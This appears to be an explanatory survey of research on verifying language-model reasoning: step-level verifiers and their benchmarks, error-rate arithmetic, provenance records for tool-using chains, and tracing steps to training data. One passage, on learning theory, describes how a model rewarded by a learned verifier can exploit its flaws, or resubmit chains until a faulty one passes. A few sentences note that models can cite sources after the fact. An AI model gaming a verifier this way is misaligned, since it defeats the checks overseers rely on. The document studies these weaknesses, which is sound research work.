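A verifier that labels the steps correctly can earn the full reward even if its written explanation is bad. Final-answer rewards have the same weakness, since a model can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning.

On 200 proofs held out from training, the trained 4B model labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of cases, up from 48.2% before training. The same amount of training on PRM800K instead raised the score to 60.3%. The comparison favours LeanPRM because the test proofs come from the same process as its training data, but it also scored more than nine points higher on two outside benchmarks.

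Four commercial models with no special training for the task scored between 71.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 80.3% (Claude Opus 5). In one run of each, all four mislabelled the same 26 proofs. Some of these cases reflect the labelling rules. One proof tries to find two zeros of a function but stops after nineteen steps without finding them. The rules count the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect, but all four models accepted every step. In another proof, step 5 asserts the result of an induction without carrying it out. Two Claude models accepted the whole proof, and the other two models objected only at step 6.

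### What the benchmark scores measure

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested the same models on outside benchmarks, including these three:

| Verifier | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.1 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 63.1 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on LeanPRM | 72.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 80.7 |
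| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 79.8 | 83.2 |

The columns look alike, but they measure different things:

| | Material | What people judged | Score in the table above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 solutions to olympiad and university competition problems | Every step | Average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected |
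| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions, from grade-school to olympiad level | The first wrong step | Harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of flawed ones whose first error the verifier located |
| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 olympiad proofs | A grade from 0 to 7 | As for Hard2Verify, with only a grade of 7 counting as correct |

Random guessing would average 50 on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, but much less on ProcessBench, which also requires identifying the first wrong step. Scores can also differ widely between tasks within one benchmark. When Pandit and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on Hard2Verify in 2025, it scored 85.7 at accepting or rejecting whole solutions but 52.5 at identifying the first wrong step.

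Scores also depend on difficulty. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, with the same task and scoring formula. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker verifiers marked nearly every step of the harder solutions as correct.

The benchmarks also define errors differently. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, while LeanPRM always counts it as one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this difference explains why training on PRM800K scored eight points higher than training on LeanPRM on ProcessBench but lower on the other two benchmarks. ProcessBench's short solutions also resemble those in PRM800K, which may be another reason.

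Scores on IMO-GradingBench aren't always comparable. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) designed it with four categories, from "correct" to "incorrect", but LeanPRM's test reduced them to two. Some researchers also show the verifier a correct solution for comparison, which isn't possible when someone is checking a new result. With such a solution, cheap models grade proofs as accurately as the best ones, according to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026).

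Human graders sometimes disagree too. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues had two experts grade 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors on a scale from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. They still agreed with each other more closely than any of 20 language models agreed with the human grades.

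### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A verifier can reject a flawed proof for a mistaken reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Experts analysed 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and a language model compared each verifier's explanation with the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an adequate explanation, so about a quarter of its correct rejections lacked one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score, which is the harmonic mean of the results on valid and invalid proofs. It scored 65.1 when the explanation counted and 74.1 when only the verdict did.

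Most models erred by accepting invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. Kong and colleagues chose these proofs because a verifier's verdicts on them varied, so error rates on ordinary proofs are probably lower.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a verifier can accept a flawed proof. The verifier may repeat the faulty argument and approve it, or it may supply the missing justification itself without reporting the gap. The second is a silent correction like those that translators into Lean make, but it leaves no formal statement for a reader to inspect.

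Naik and colleagues compared four open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at checking olympiad proofs. Average accuracy, with valid and invalid proofs weighted equally, ranged from 76.6% for the open Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models were less consistent, giving the same verdict three times in a row up to 25 percentage points less often. Prompt wording also had a large effect. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading made GPT-5.2 reject so many valid proofs that its accuracy fell by 27 points.

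A certificate from a system that checks reasoning steps can likewise be fairly good evidence for an answer but much weaker evidence for the argument behind it. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that rewrites a model's answer as a chain of steps, has language models judge each step, and either certifies the answer or declines. On graduate-level science questions, 87.6% of the certified answers were right, compared with 56.3% of the model's first answers, though the system certified an answer in only 35% of attempts. When other language models read the certified chains without the answer key, they accepted only 61.0% to 67.6% of them, depending on how the researchers combined their verdicts. These models saw an abridged version of each chain, and no person checked whether they or the system had judged the chains correctly.

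A refusal to certify also doesn't always mean that a judge found fault. In a separate run of 100 problems, 88 finished without a technical failure, but 52 of those 88 never reached a judge because the system couldn't build a well-formed chain.

### From single steps to whole chains

Like solvers, verifiers pass long chains least often. Suppose one judges each correct step rightly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The probability that a correct chain of 30 steps passes without a flag is

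0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Nearly half of all perfect chains of this length would get at least one false alarm. To pass 95% of them, the verifier would have to accept 99.8% of correct steps. In practice, false alarms may cluster in unusual or difficult chains. More perfect chains would then pass, and the rest would each get several false alarms.

False alarms also determine how far anyone can trust a flag. Take 1,000 steps, of which 5% are faulty, and a verifier that catches 90% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. It catches 45 of the 50 faulty steps and flags 47.5 of the 950 correct ones, on average. The share of flags that are right is

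45 / (45 + 47.5) ≈ 0.49.

More than half of the flags are on good steps. Catching every faulty step would raise the share of correct flags to only 51%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 83%. If only 1% of steps were faulty, just 15% of the original verifier's flags would be correct. A better model writes fewer faulty steps, so a smaller share of the same verifier's flags will be correct.

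Overall accuracy hides all this. A program that accepts every step without reading it would be right about 95% of the 1,000 steps.

### The first visible error and the first actual one

A checker may flag a real error but miss the earlier step where the reasoning went wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test chain about what damaged the pancreatic cells of a ten-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes. The chain commits to an unsupported cause at step 2. Steps 3 and 4 contain plausible statements about genes and immune cells, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells make insulin, and furosemide is a drug that increases urination, so the mistake at step 5 is obvious. Graph of Verification, which checks each block against the text before it, located the error at step 5. Correcting only that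 word would leave the unsupported cause from step 2 in place.

Wang and colleagues' method, PRO, looks in both directions. For each step i it makes two judgements:

- Iᵢ = 1 if the question and the earlier steps support step i, and 0 if they don't.
- Oᵢ = 1 if step i is a valid basis for step i + 1, and 0 if it isn't.

An ordinary checker stops at the first step with Iᵢ = 0. PRO also treats a step as suspicious if Iᵢ = 1 and Oᵢ = 0, meaning that it seemed fine given the steps before it but doesn't support what comes next. Wang and colleagues prove that this combined test never gives its first warning later than the ordinary one, because it keeps the ordinary condition and adds another. They also show that two chains can have the same I values throughout but different O values, so a checker that only looks back can't distinguish them. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions,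 and neither shows that the earlier warning is in the right place.

To find where an error started, PRO divides a suspicious passage into smaller steps and checks it again. If the problem persists, a language model lists up to five steps where the error might have started. PRO rewrites each one and tests whether the change restores consistency with the steps around it, then uses the results to choose the most likely origin. In the diabetes example, it chose step 2.

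The gains were uneven. On grade-school problems with Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located as many errors as Graph of Verification. On medical chains with the same model, it located more of the errors (40.0%, compared with 27.6% for Graph of Verification) but accepted fewer of the correct chains (71.1%, compared with 81.8%). One possible cause is that the test for O compares only neighbouring steps, so a correct step may fail it by relying on something much earlier in the chain.

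The first error in a proof may not be the one that invalidates it. The experts who annotated AdvancedMathBench had to distinguish fatal errors from recoverable ones, because model-written proofs often contain a notation error several steps before the fatal one. A verifier that stops at the first error would report the notation error and never reach the fatal one.

### What learning theory says about verifiers

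Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study how many labelled chains a learner needs to find a good verifier. Their learner chooses from a set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It sees random chains with the first faulty step marked and picks any candidate that gets all of them right. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier errs on at most a share ε of new chains, provided the number of training chains is at least

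(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of candidates.

The proof is short. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of chains judges m random chains all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Multiplying by |H| bounds the chance that any such candidate judges all m correctly, and the formula gives an m large enough to bring this bound below δ. With a million candidates, 369 chains are enough for 99% confidence that any candidate that judges them all correctly has an error rate of at most 5%. A similar result covers infinite families of verifiers, and the number of chains it requires grows only with the logarithm of the maximum chain length.

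This guarantee covers new chains drawn at random from the same source as the training chains. It fails when a model can keep submitting chains until one passes. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 5% of faulty chains, and a model submits 20 faulty chains for a problem it can't solve. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A model that learns from each rejection could have an even higher chance. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the same danger in training, where a model rewarded by a learned verifier can exploit the verifier's flaws without reasoning any better.

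Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal, a "trustable" verifier, which for most problems accepts no faulty chain, however many a model tries. The data required depends on how many correct chains the verifier must accept. If each problem has only a few approved solutions and the training data includes all of them, the number of training problems needed still grows with ln |H|, but the verifier may reject every other correct solution. If a problem has many correct solutions and the training data includes only one, chosen at random, the learned verifier can safely accept a chain only when every candidate verifier that fits the data accepts it. The data required can then grow in proportion to |H|, so a million candidates could require on the order of a million examples instead of a few hundred. Some families of verifiers have a structure that avoids this growth.

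The theory also assumes that the labels are right. LeanPRM's audit suggests that many of its labels are wrong, and a learner that must fit every label would then discard the perfect verifier.

### Do models share blind spots?

Language models learn from much the same text, so a bad argument that convinces the model writing it may also convince the model checking it. The 26 proofs that all four commercial models mislabelled seem to support this objection. If the models had failed independently at their measured rates, the expected number of shared failures among 200 proofs would be

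200 × 0.283 × 0.247 × 0.217 × 0.197 ≈ 0.6.

The labelling rules account for some of the 26, and some proofs are harder for any checker. Three of the four models also come from one company. But it would be a mistake to add up the models' separate error rates as if their errors were independent.

Checking repeatedly removes only the errors that come from chance variation between runs. If a verifier detects a flaw in 60% of its runs, a majority vote over many runs will almost always catch it, but if it detects the flaw in 10%, the vote will almost always miss it. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) observed such a limit in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, where they had gpt-oss-120b, an open model, judge each solution up to 64 times. The share of invalid solutions the model rejected rose at first and then levelled off. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found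 similarly modest gains on programming tasks, where 16 evaluations instead of one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%.

Pessimistic checking rejects a proof if any reading finds a flaw, instead of taking a majority vote. Kong and colleagues use eight readings and accept a proof only if all of them approve it. If the model has an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw on each reading, it will find the flaw in at least one of the eight 94% of the time. Repeated readings don't help with flaws that the model never notices. The rule also increases false alarms. If each reading has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, the proof passes all eight only 66% of the time.

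Checking a proof with different prompts finds more errors than repeating the same prompt. Naik and colleagues used Claude Code to search for prompts and found 12 that examine a proof in different ways. Models tend to correct errors silently, so one prompt tells the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. gpt-oss-120b found 137 of 140 errors with these prompts and 108 with the strictest single prompt, so it could evidently detect most of the errors it missed with the single prompt. However, GPT-5 Mini had identified the 140 errors with the help of correct solutions, and people inspected only 15 of its annotations.

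These prompts rejected too many valid proofs to be useful alone. Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set of 12 calls, which accepts a proof if at least eight approve. On one benchmark, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, similar to that of the large commercial models.

Nie and colleagues get a similar improvement by splitting the job in two. In their method, OSVerify, a model first searches the whole solution and then smaller and smaller parts of it for possible errors. The same model then examines each proposed error separately and decides whether it is real and serious. They set the threshold for rejection so that at most 5% of valid solutions failed, and measured the share of invalid ones that gpt-oss-120b rejected:

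| Problems | Voting over 16 verdicts | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| Research mathematics | 35.9% | 58.0% |

On the research problems, OSVerify also did better than voting when both used the same number of tokens. Adding OSVerify's second stage to Pseudo-Formalization, the modular method of Barkallah and colleagues, raised the share rejected on Hard2Verify from 89.6% to 94.4%. The researchers chose each threshold using the test data, so results on new problems could be worse.

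Gupta and colleagues had pairs of open models judge the certified chains. Each model accepted roughly nine out of ten, but the verdicts in each pair agreed barely more often than expected by chance. The models mostly rejected different chains, so they aren't simply copies of each other. But nobody knows which rejections were right, and a system that accepts only chains that both models accept might be discarding some at random.

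Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints that offer solutions to major problems. It found mistakes in every one, which experts confirmed, though the main results held after revision. It also found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers had missed it, and so had 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. The two models shared a blind spot that a different way of using language models exposed. The confirmed mistakes give a minimum number of errors in these papers. Estimating how many remain would take a check that doesn't depend on language models, such as a formal proof or a full reading by specialists.

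## Recording which sources each step used

A verifier can judge a step correct without identifying its sources. If a chain of reasoning includes the date of a company's first motorcycle race, the date may have come from the question, a retrieved document, a tool's output or an earlier step. It may also have come from the model's training data, which a log of the conversation can't show. Sources outside the model are easier to record because the surrounding software handles every document and tool output before the model reads it.

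### Where, why and how

Database researchers have studied the origins of data for much longer. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) separates three questions about a query's result: where the query copied a value from, which inputs were enough to produce the result, and how the query combined them.

Their example is a travel portal with one table of agencies and another of tours. A query for the name and phone number of every agency that runs boat tours returns BayTours, 415-1200, among its results.

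- Where: the query copied the phone number from BayTours' row in the table of agencies.
- Why: that row and either one of BayTours' two boat tours are enough for the result. Each sufficient set is a "witness".
- How: the query joined the agency's row to a boat tour, which it could do in two ways.

In the pencil example, the model could have copied "12" from a particular place in the question, but it had to compute 36. A reader who doubts the 36 needs its witness, which is "3 boxes" together with "12 pencils".

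The result alone doesn't show where a value came from. BayTours' name appears in both tables, and two queries that always return the same results can copy it from different tables. Similarly, if two documents give the same date, a step in a chain of thought looks the same whichever document the model copied it from.

### Provenance polynomials

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) uses a polynomial to record how a result was derived from its sources. Each letter in the polynomial stands for a source. Multiplication combines sources that a derivation needs together, and addition separates alternative derivations.

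Suppose a chain concludes that Charlie was under 21 in 2023. Source a gives his year of birth, source b establishes that the year in question is 2023, and source c is a school letter from 2023 that gives his age as 18. The conclusion follows from a and b together, or from c alone, so its polynomial is

ab + c.

If a is unreliable, we delete it by replacing it with 0. That leaves 0 × b + c = c, so c still supports the conclusion. If we also delete c, the result is 0, which means the conclusion has no support left.

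A plain list of sources isn't enough to tell whether a conclusion survives when one of them is deleted. Conclusions with the polynomials ab + c and a(b + c) both use sources a, b and c, but deleting a destroys only the second conclusion. In slides from the same year, Green and colleagues give deletions and conditions on trust as their reasons for wanting the extra detail.

Replacing every letter in the same polynomial with 1 gives 2, the number of derivations. We can also read multiplication as "and" and addition as "or" to find the probability that at least one derivation has only reliable sources. If each source is independently reliable with probability 0.9, that probability is 1 − (1 − 0.81)(1 − 0.9) = 0.981.

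If a chain gives only one argument for its answer, its polynomial is a single product, and the answer depends on every source in it. The polynomial gains a plus sign when the model confirms a result by another route. Lee and colleagues found with ReasoningFlow that reasoning models often go back over a finished answer. But if both routes start from the same misread number, the polynomial has the form a(b + c), where a is the misread number, and the second route does not protect against the misreading.

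Databases can compute these polynomials automatically because queries follow exact rules. For a chain of thought, someone first has to decide whether a and b are enough for the conclusion, which again means checking validity. The polynomials also can't represent conclusions that depend on something being absent, because adding a source to a polynomial never removes a conclusion. "The contract mentions no penalty" depends on every page of the contract, and one new page could overturn it.

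### Recording a tool-using chain

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, is a general standard for provenance records. It describes entities (such as documents and values), activities (such as a search) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). The relations it defines include an activity using or generating an entity, and one entity deriving from another.

A case from Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, shows what such a record contains. A model receives a picture and has to say when a manufacturer shown in it first entered motorcycle racing. In PROV's terms, the model is an agent and its work consists of four activities:

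| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the image | The picture | A description that identifies the manufacturer |
| Reading text in the image | The picture | The visible text |
| Searching the web | A query about the manufacturer | A result with the date |
| Writing the answer | The question and all three outputs | The answer |

The software that runs the tools can log the first three rows without input from the model. For the last row, it can record that all three outputs were in the context, but not which of them the answer derives from. PROV-DM illustrates the difference with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. In the motorcycle case, the visible text corresponds to that paint, since the answer cites only the description and the search result. By design,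 the standard doesn't specify how to establish that one thing derives from another.

PROV's core relations also don't include "supports" or "contradicts". *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to the prompts, responses and decisions of AI agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates the record of what happened from the record of which evidence supports which claim. An answer can derive from a document that doesn't support it, for example if the model misreads the document. None of the benchmarks listed in the survey tests a complete chain of provenance.

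### TRACER

TRACER has the model state the missing links itself. After the tool calls, the model writes its answer and attaches at least one record to each sentence. A record names a tool call, gives the exact piece of evidence from its output, and classifies the relation between evidence and sentence:

- Quotation: the sentence repeats the evidence. The text reader returns "Yamaha", and the sentence reports that the image contains the word "Yamaha".
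- Compression: the sentence shortens the evidence without adding anything.
- Inference: the sentence follows from the evidence by comparison, combination or calculation.

A checker then tests whether the tool call took place, whether the evidence appears in its output, and whether the stated relation holds. For text, a program could do the first two tests by simple comparison, but the third takes judgement. In the evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro performed all three.

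Yu and colleagues first trained a model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on examples with such records, and then rewarded it for its own attempts:

reward = A × T × (1 + 0.5 × C)

A is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if every record passes the checks and 0 otherwise. C is the share of tool calls that at least one valid record cites. In the motorcycle case, a right answer that cites two of its three tool calls scores 1 + 0.5 × ⅔ ≈ 1.33. Without the unnecessary call to read text in the image, the same answer scores 1.5. An answer with one invented quotation scores 0. The model receives separate credit for each tool call that a correct, fully traceable answer cites. After this training, it answered the motorcycle question without the text-reading call.

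The test set had 2,550 questions:

| Training | Right answers | Tool calls | Answers whose records all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use only | 70.9% | 4,949 | |
| Examples with records | 73.6% | 4,034 | 77.5% |
| Examples, then the full reward | 78.2% | 3,486 | 93.6% |
| Examples, then the reward without C | 75.1% | 4,251 | 87.3% |
| Examples, then the reward without T | 74.6% | 3,839 | 91.7% |

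Requiring sources made the model more accurate and reduced its tool calls by 30%. Surprisingly, removing T lowered the share of answers with valid records by only two points, while removing C lowered it more. One likely reason is that C counts only calls cited in valid records, so it also rewards validity.

The records cover the sentences of the final answer but not the reasoning between tool calls. TRACER's training examples have another weakness, because Yu and colleagues gave a model the finished tool calls and the correct answer before having it write each explanation with citations.

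### Checking each link of a multi-hop chain

Multi-hop questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, need facts from several documents. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks the reasoning for such questions while the model writes it. Each step has to be a triple of two names and a relation, for example (film, directed by, person) and then (person, born in, city).

SAFE uses a separate verifier trained to accept a triple only if the supplied passages explicitly support both names and the relation between them. The verifier first checks for steps that repeat or don't connect to the chain, then for names or relations missing from the passages, and then for wrong relations between names that do appear. If a step fails, the model receives a diagnosis and a suggested correction before it continues. SAFE is stricter than VeriCoT, which also accepts common-sense premises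 and labels them as such.

On three sets of questions, five open models averaged 76.7% right answers with no verification and 85.6% with SAFE. When each model checked its own steps, the average was 75.2%. These scores measure answers, so they don't show how often the passages supported a step that the verifier accepted.

The test also left out every question for which Kwon and colleagues' own procedure couldn't trace a path of triples through the passages to the answer. These were 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the collection, even though each question came with passages meant to contain the evidence. Some of the failures may be mistakes in extracting the triples. Others come from gaps in the passages, and anyone who requires a source for every step will have to decide how to handle those gaps.

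### Redacting the cited passages

A checker can also test a citation by hiding the cited passage. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) have a model write each step with the passages it cites and, optionally, a confidence o. A verifier estimates the probability that the text supports the step, first with the full text (p₁) and then with a placeholder in place of the cited passages' contents (p₀).

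The method converts these probabilities into bits with a standard measure of how far one probability is from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(x‖y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y))

The method flags a step if the cited passages supply fewer bits of evidence, D(p₁‖p₀), than the claimed confidence requires, D(o‖p₀).

Suppose a model claims a confidence of 0.9 for a step. The verifier gives the step a probability of 0.7 with the cited passage and 0.2 without it. The claim then requires

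0.9 log₂(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.95 − 0.30 = 1.65 bits,

and the passage supplies

0.7 log₂(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.8) ≈ 1.27 − 0.42 = 0.84 bits.

The method flags this step, which is the first in the table below. The other two steps pass.

| Claimed confidence (o) | Full text (p₁) | Passage redacted (p₀) | Bits required | Bits supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.65 | 0.84 | Flagged |
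| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.65 | 1.94 | Passes |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.07 | Passes |

The last row shows a weakness in the rule, because the step passes even though hiding the cited passage makes almost no difference to it. Whenever o and p₁ are both higher than p₀, the passage supplies enough bits exactly when p₁ is at least as high as o. The verdict then depends only on whether the full text justifies the claimed confidence, not on the redaction. The number of bits supplied, which is 1.94 in the second row and 0.07 in the third, is more informative about the citation itself.

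Karim and colleagues tested the method with a fixed target of 0.75 in place of the model's own confidence. In an artificial task, Mistral-7B had to recall a value after 2,048 tokens of filler. Its answers were right 99.5% of the time when they passed the audit and 63.7% when they didn't. On QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 83.3% and 61.5%, but only 21% of its answers passed, so about 73% of the right answers were flagged. Even with the full text, the verifier's average probability was only 0.40. Many flags may therefore come from the verifier's generally low probabilities and not from bad citations.

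The placeholder can itself affect the result, since a visible gap may make a verifier more cautious. In the QuALITY test, Karim and colleagues therefore also tried versions that deleted the passages, masked them at the same length, or removed all the evidence. They passed an answer only if it met the target in every version.

### Sources that support a step and sources the model used

A source supports a step if the step follows from it. The model used the source if the source affected what the model wrote. The motorcycle question shows how the two can come apart:

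| | The model used the source | The model didn't use the source |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports the date | The model takes the date from a search result | The model remembers the date and cites a search result that agrees |
| The source doesn't support the date | The model takes the date from a page about a different company | The model remembers the date and cites an irrelevant page |

The main objection to asking a model for its sources is that it can cite them after it has reached its answer, as in the top right cell. The quotation there is genuine and the date follows from it, so the record passes all of TRACER's checks. Yu and colleagues accept this, and say their records show how claims depend on evidence, not how the model computed them. *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compares asking a model which evidence it used with an auditor asking a company whether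 its transactions were legitimate.

When Kwon and colleagues removed one of the necessary passages from each question, three models still answered 45% of the questions correctly. The models may have remembered the missing fact, guessed it, or worked it out from the remaining passages. If the passage had been there, they could have cited it without needing it. Such a citation is enough for a clinician checking only whether a guideline supports a dose, but not for an auditor checking why the model recommended that dose.

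Redaction only partly answers the objection, and how far it does depends on which model reads the redacted text. Karim and colleagues rerun the verifier, so their test measures whether the source supports the step. They acknowledge that a model could pass the test with a trace that it rationalised afterwards. To test whether the model that wrote the step used the source, someone has to rerun that model.

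Anbalagan and colleagues do this with whole tool outputs. Their system first ranks the outputs, mainly by how similar their text is to the answer and to the model's reasoning. In one test, an AI career adviser recommended that an invented student become a policy analyst, and the student's social media profile ranked highest, with a score of 0.74. When the researchers excluded the profile and ran the adviser again, it recommended data science. The researchers warn that the score doesn't measure cause. A source that an answer discusses at length and then rejects could also score highly. The rerun is better evidence that the profile affected the recommendation, but a model can give different answers to identical inputs, so one changed answer might be due to chance.

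Reruns can also miss a source that the model used. If a conclusion has the polynomial ab + c, the model may have relied on a and b but still reach the conclusion from c when a is removed. Yu and colleagues filtered their training examples by removing evidence and discarding any citation whose removal changed nothing. They note that the same information may have been available elsewhere in the tool outputs or in the model's memory. Removing a and c together would show the dependence, but ten sources have 1,023 possible combinations to remove, and editing the input can't remove the model's memory.

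If removing a source changes the answer, that doesn't prove the source was used as cited. For example, a picture of a motorcycle may lead the model to give a date it learned in training. The model wouldn't give the date without the picture, but the picture doesn't contain the date.

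## Tracing a step to training data or to a teacher model

The pencil question contains the numbers 3 and 12 but doesn't say to multiply them. A model that writes "multiply the boxes by the pencils" learned to do so in training. Saying that the step "came from training" can mean at least three things:

- The training data contains the same words, perhaps in a school worksheet.
- The model would have been less likely to write the step if certain examples had been missing from its training data.
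- The model learned a general procedure, multiplying the number of groups by the size of each, from thousands of examples, and no single one of them was necessary.

A worksheet in the training data may contain the exact sentence used in a reasoning step and still have had no effect on whether the model wrote it, because many other documents teach the same procedure.

### Searching for the same words

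*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the entire training data of Olmo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The training data for one of these models contains 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The search is fast because the researchers sorted the text in advance, so the program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

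OLMoTrace finds the longest passages of a response that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages with the rarest combinations of tokens, about 23 per response on average, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, Olmo correctly solved a competition problem that required counting the ways to choose 4 things from 10. The line in which Olmo calculated this number, 210, appeared verbatim in the data from the last stage of training.

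Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. Many other documents explain how to choose 4 things from 10, and the model might have written the same line without the matching one. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) also points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the data.

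A missing match doesn't rule out a source, since changing a few names is enough to prevent one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse at ranking the true source highly than a method that compares many small fragments.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's answers to moral questions and found little copied text. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the intermediate reasoning and about 1% in the decision. The reasoning is probably the longest part of such a response, so these shares don't show that the model copies at a higher rate when it reasons.

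### Estimating the effect of one example

The most direct way to find out whether a training example mattered is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. This is impractical for billions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. The derivation below follows *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025).

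The loss L measures how badly a model predicts a text. Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. At that minimum, the gradient of the average loss, which is the list of its slopes in every parameter, is zero. Now give one training example z a little extra weight ε. The parameters shift by a small amount Δ to a new minimum, where the slopes must again cancel:

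HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Where it is nearly flat, a small push moves the parameters a long way, and the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ takes this into account. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on a test text gives the effect on that text for each unit of weight:

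influence of z on the test text = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

If the result is negative, extra weight on z lowers the test loss, so z helped. Setting ε to −1/n gives an estimate of the effect of removing z.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the estimate is. Let the parameter θ be a guess at a number, with a loss of ½(θ − y)² on each training example y. If the examples are 2, 4 and 9, the best θ is their mean, 5. H is 1, and the gradient on the example 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will change θ by ⅓ × (−4) ≈ −1.33, to about 3.67. The true new value is 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The predicted change has the right direction but is too small, because removing a third of the data isn't a small change. With 1,000 examples, the predicted change would be wrong by only 0.1%.

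Language models don't fully meet the derivation's assumptions. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the Hessian may then have no usable inverse. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters would also have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers therefore add a constant to the diagonal to make the matrix invertible, and use an approximation instead of the full matrix. One such approximation, K-FAC, is built from much smaller matrices for each layer of the model.

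### Procedures and answers

By 2024 these approximations had become good enough for studying reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the responses of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple reasoning questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line.

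When two reasoning questions needed the same procedure with different numbers, the same documents tended to influence both. Factual questions mostly had different influential documents from each other. The researchers also looked for the answers among the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
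|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

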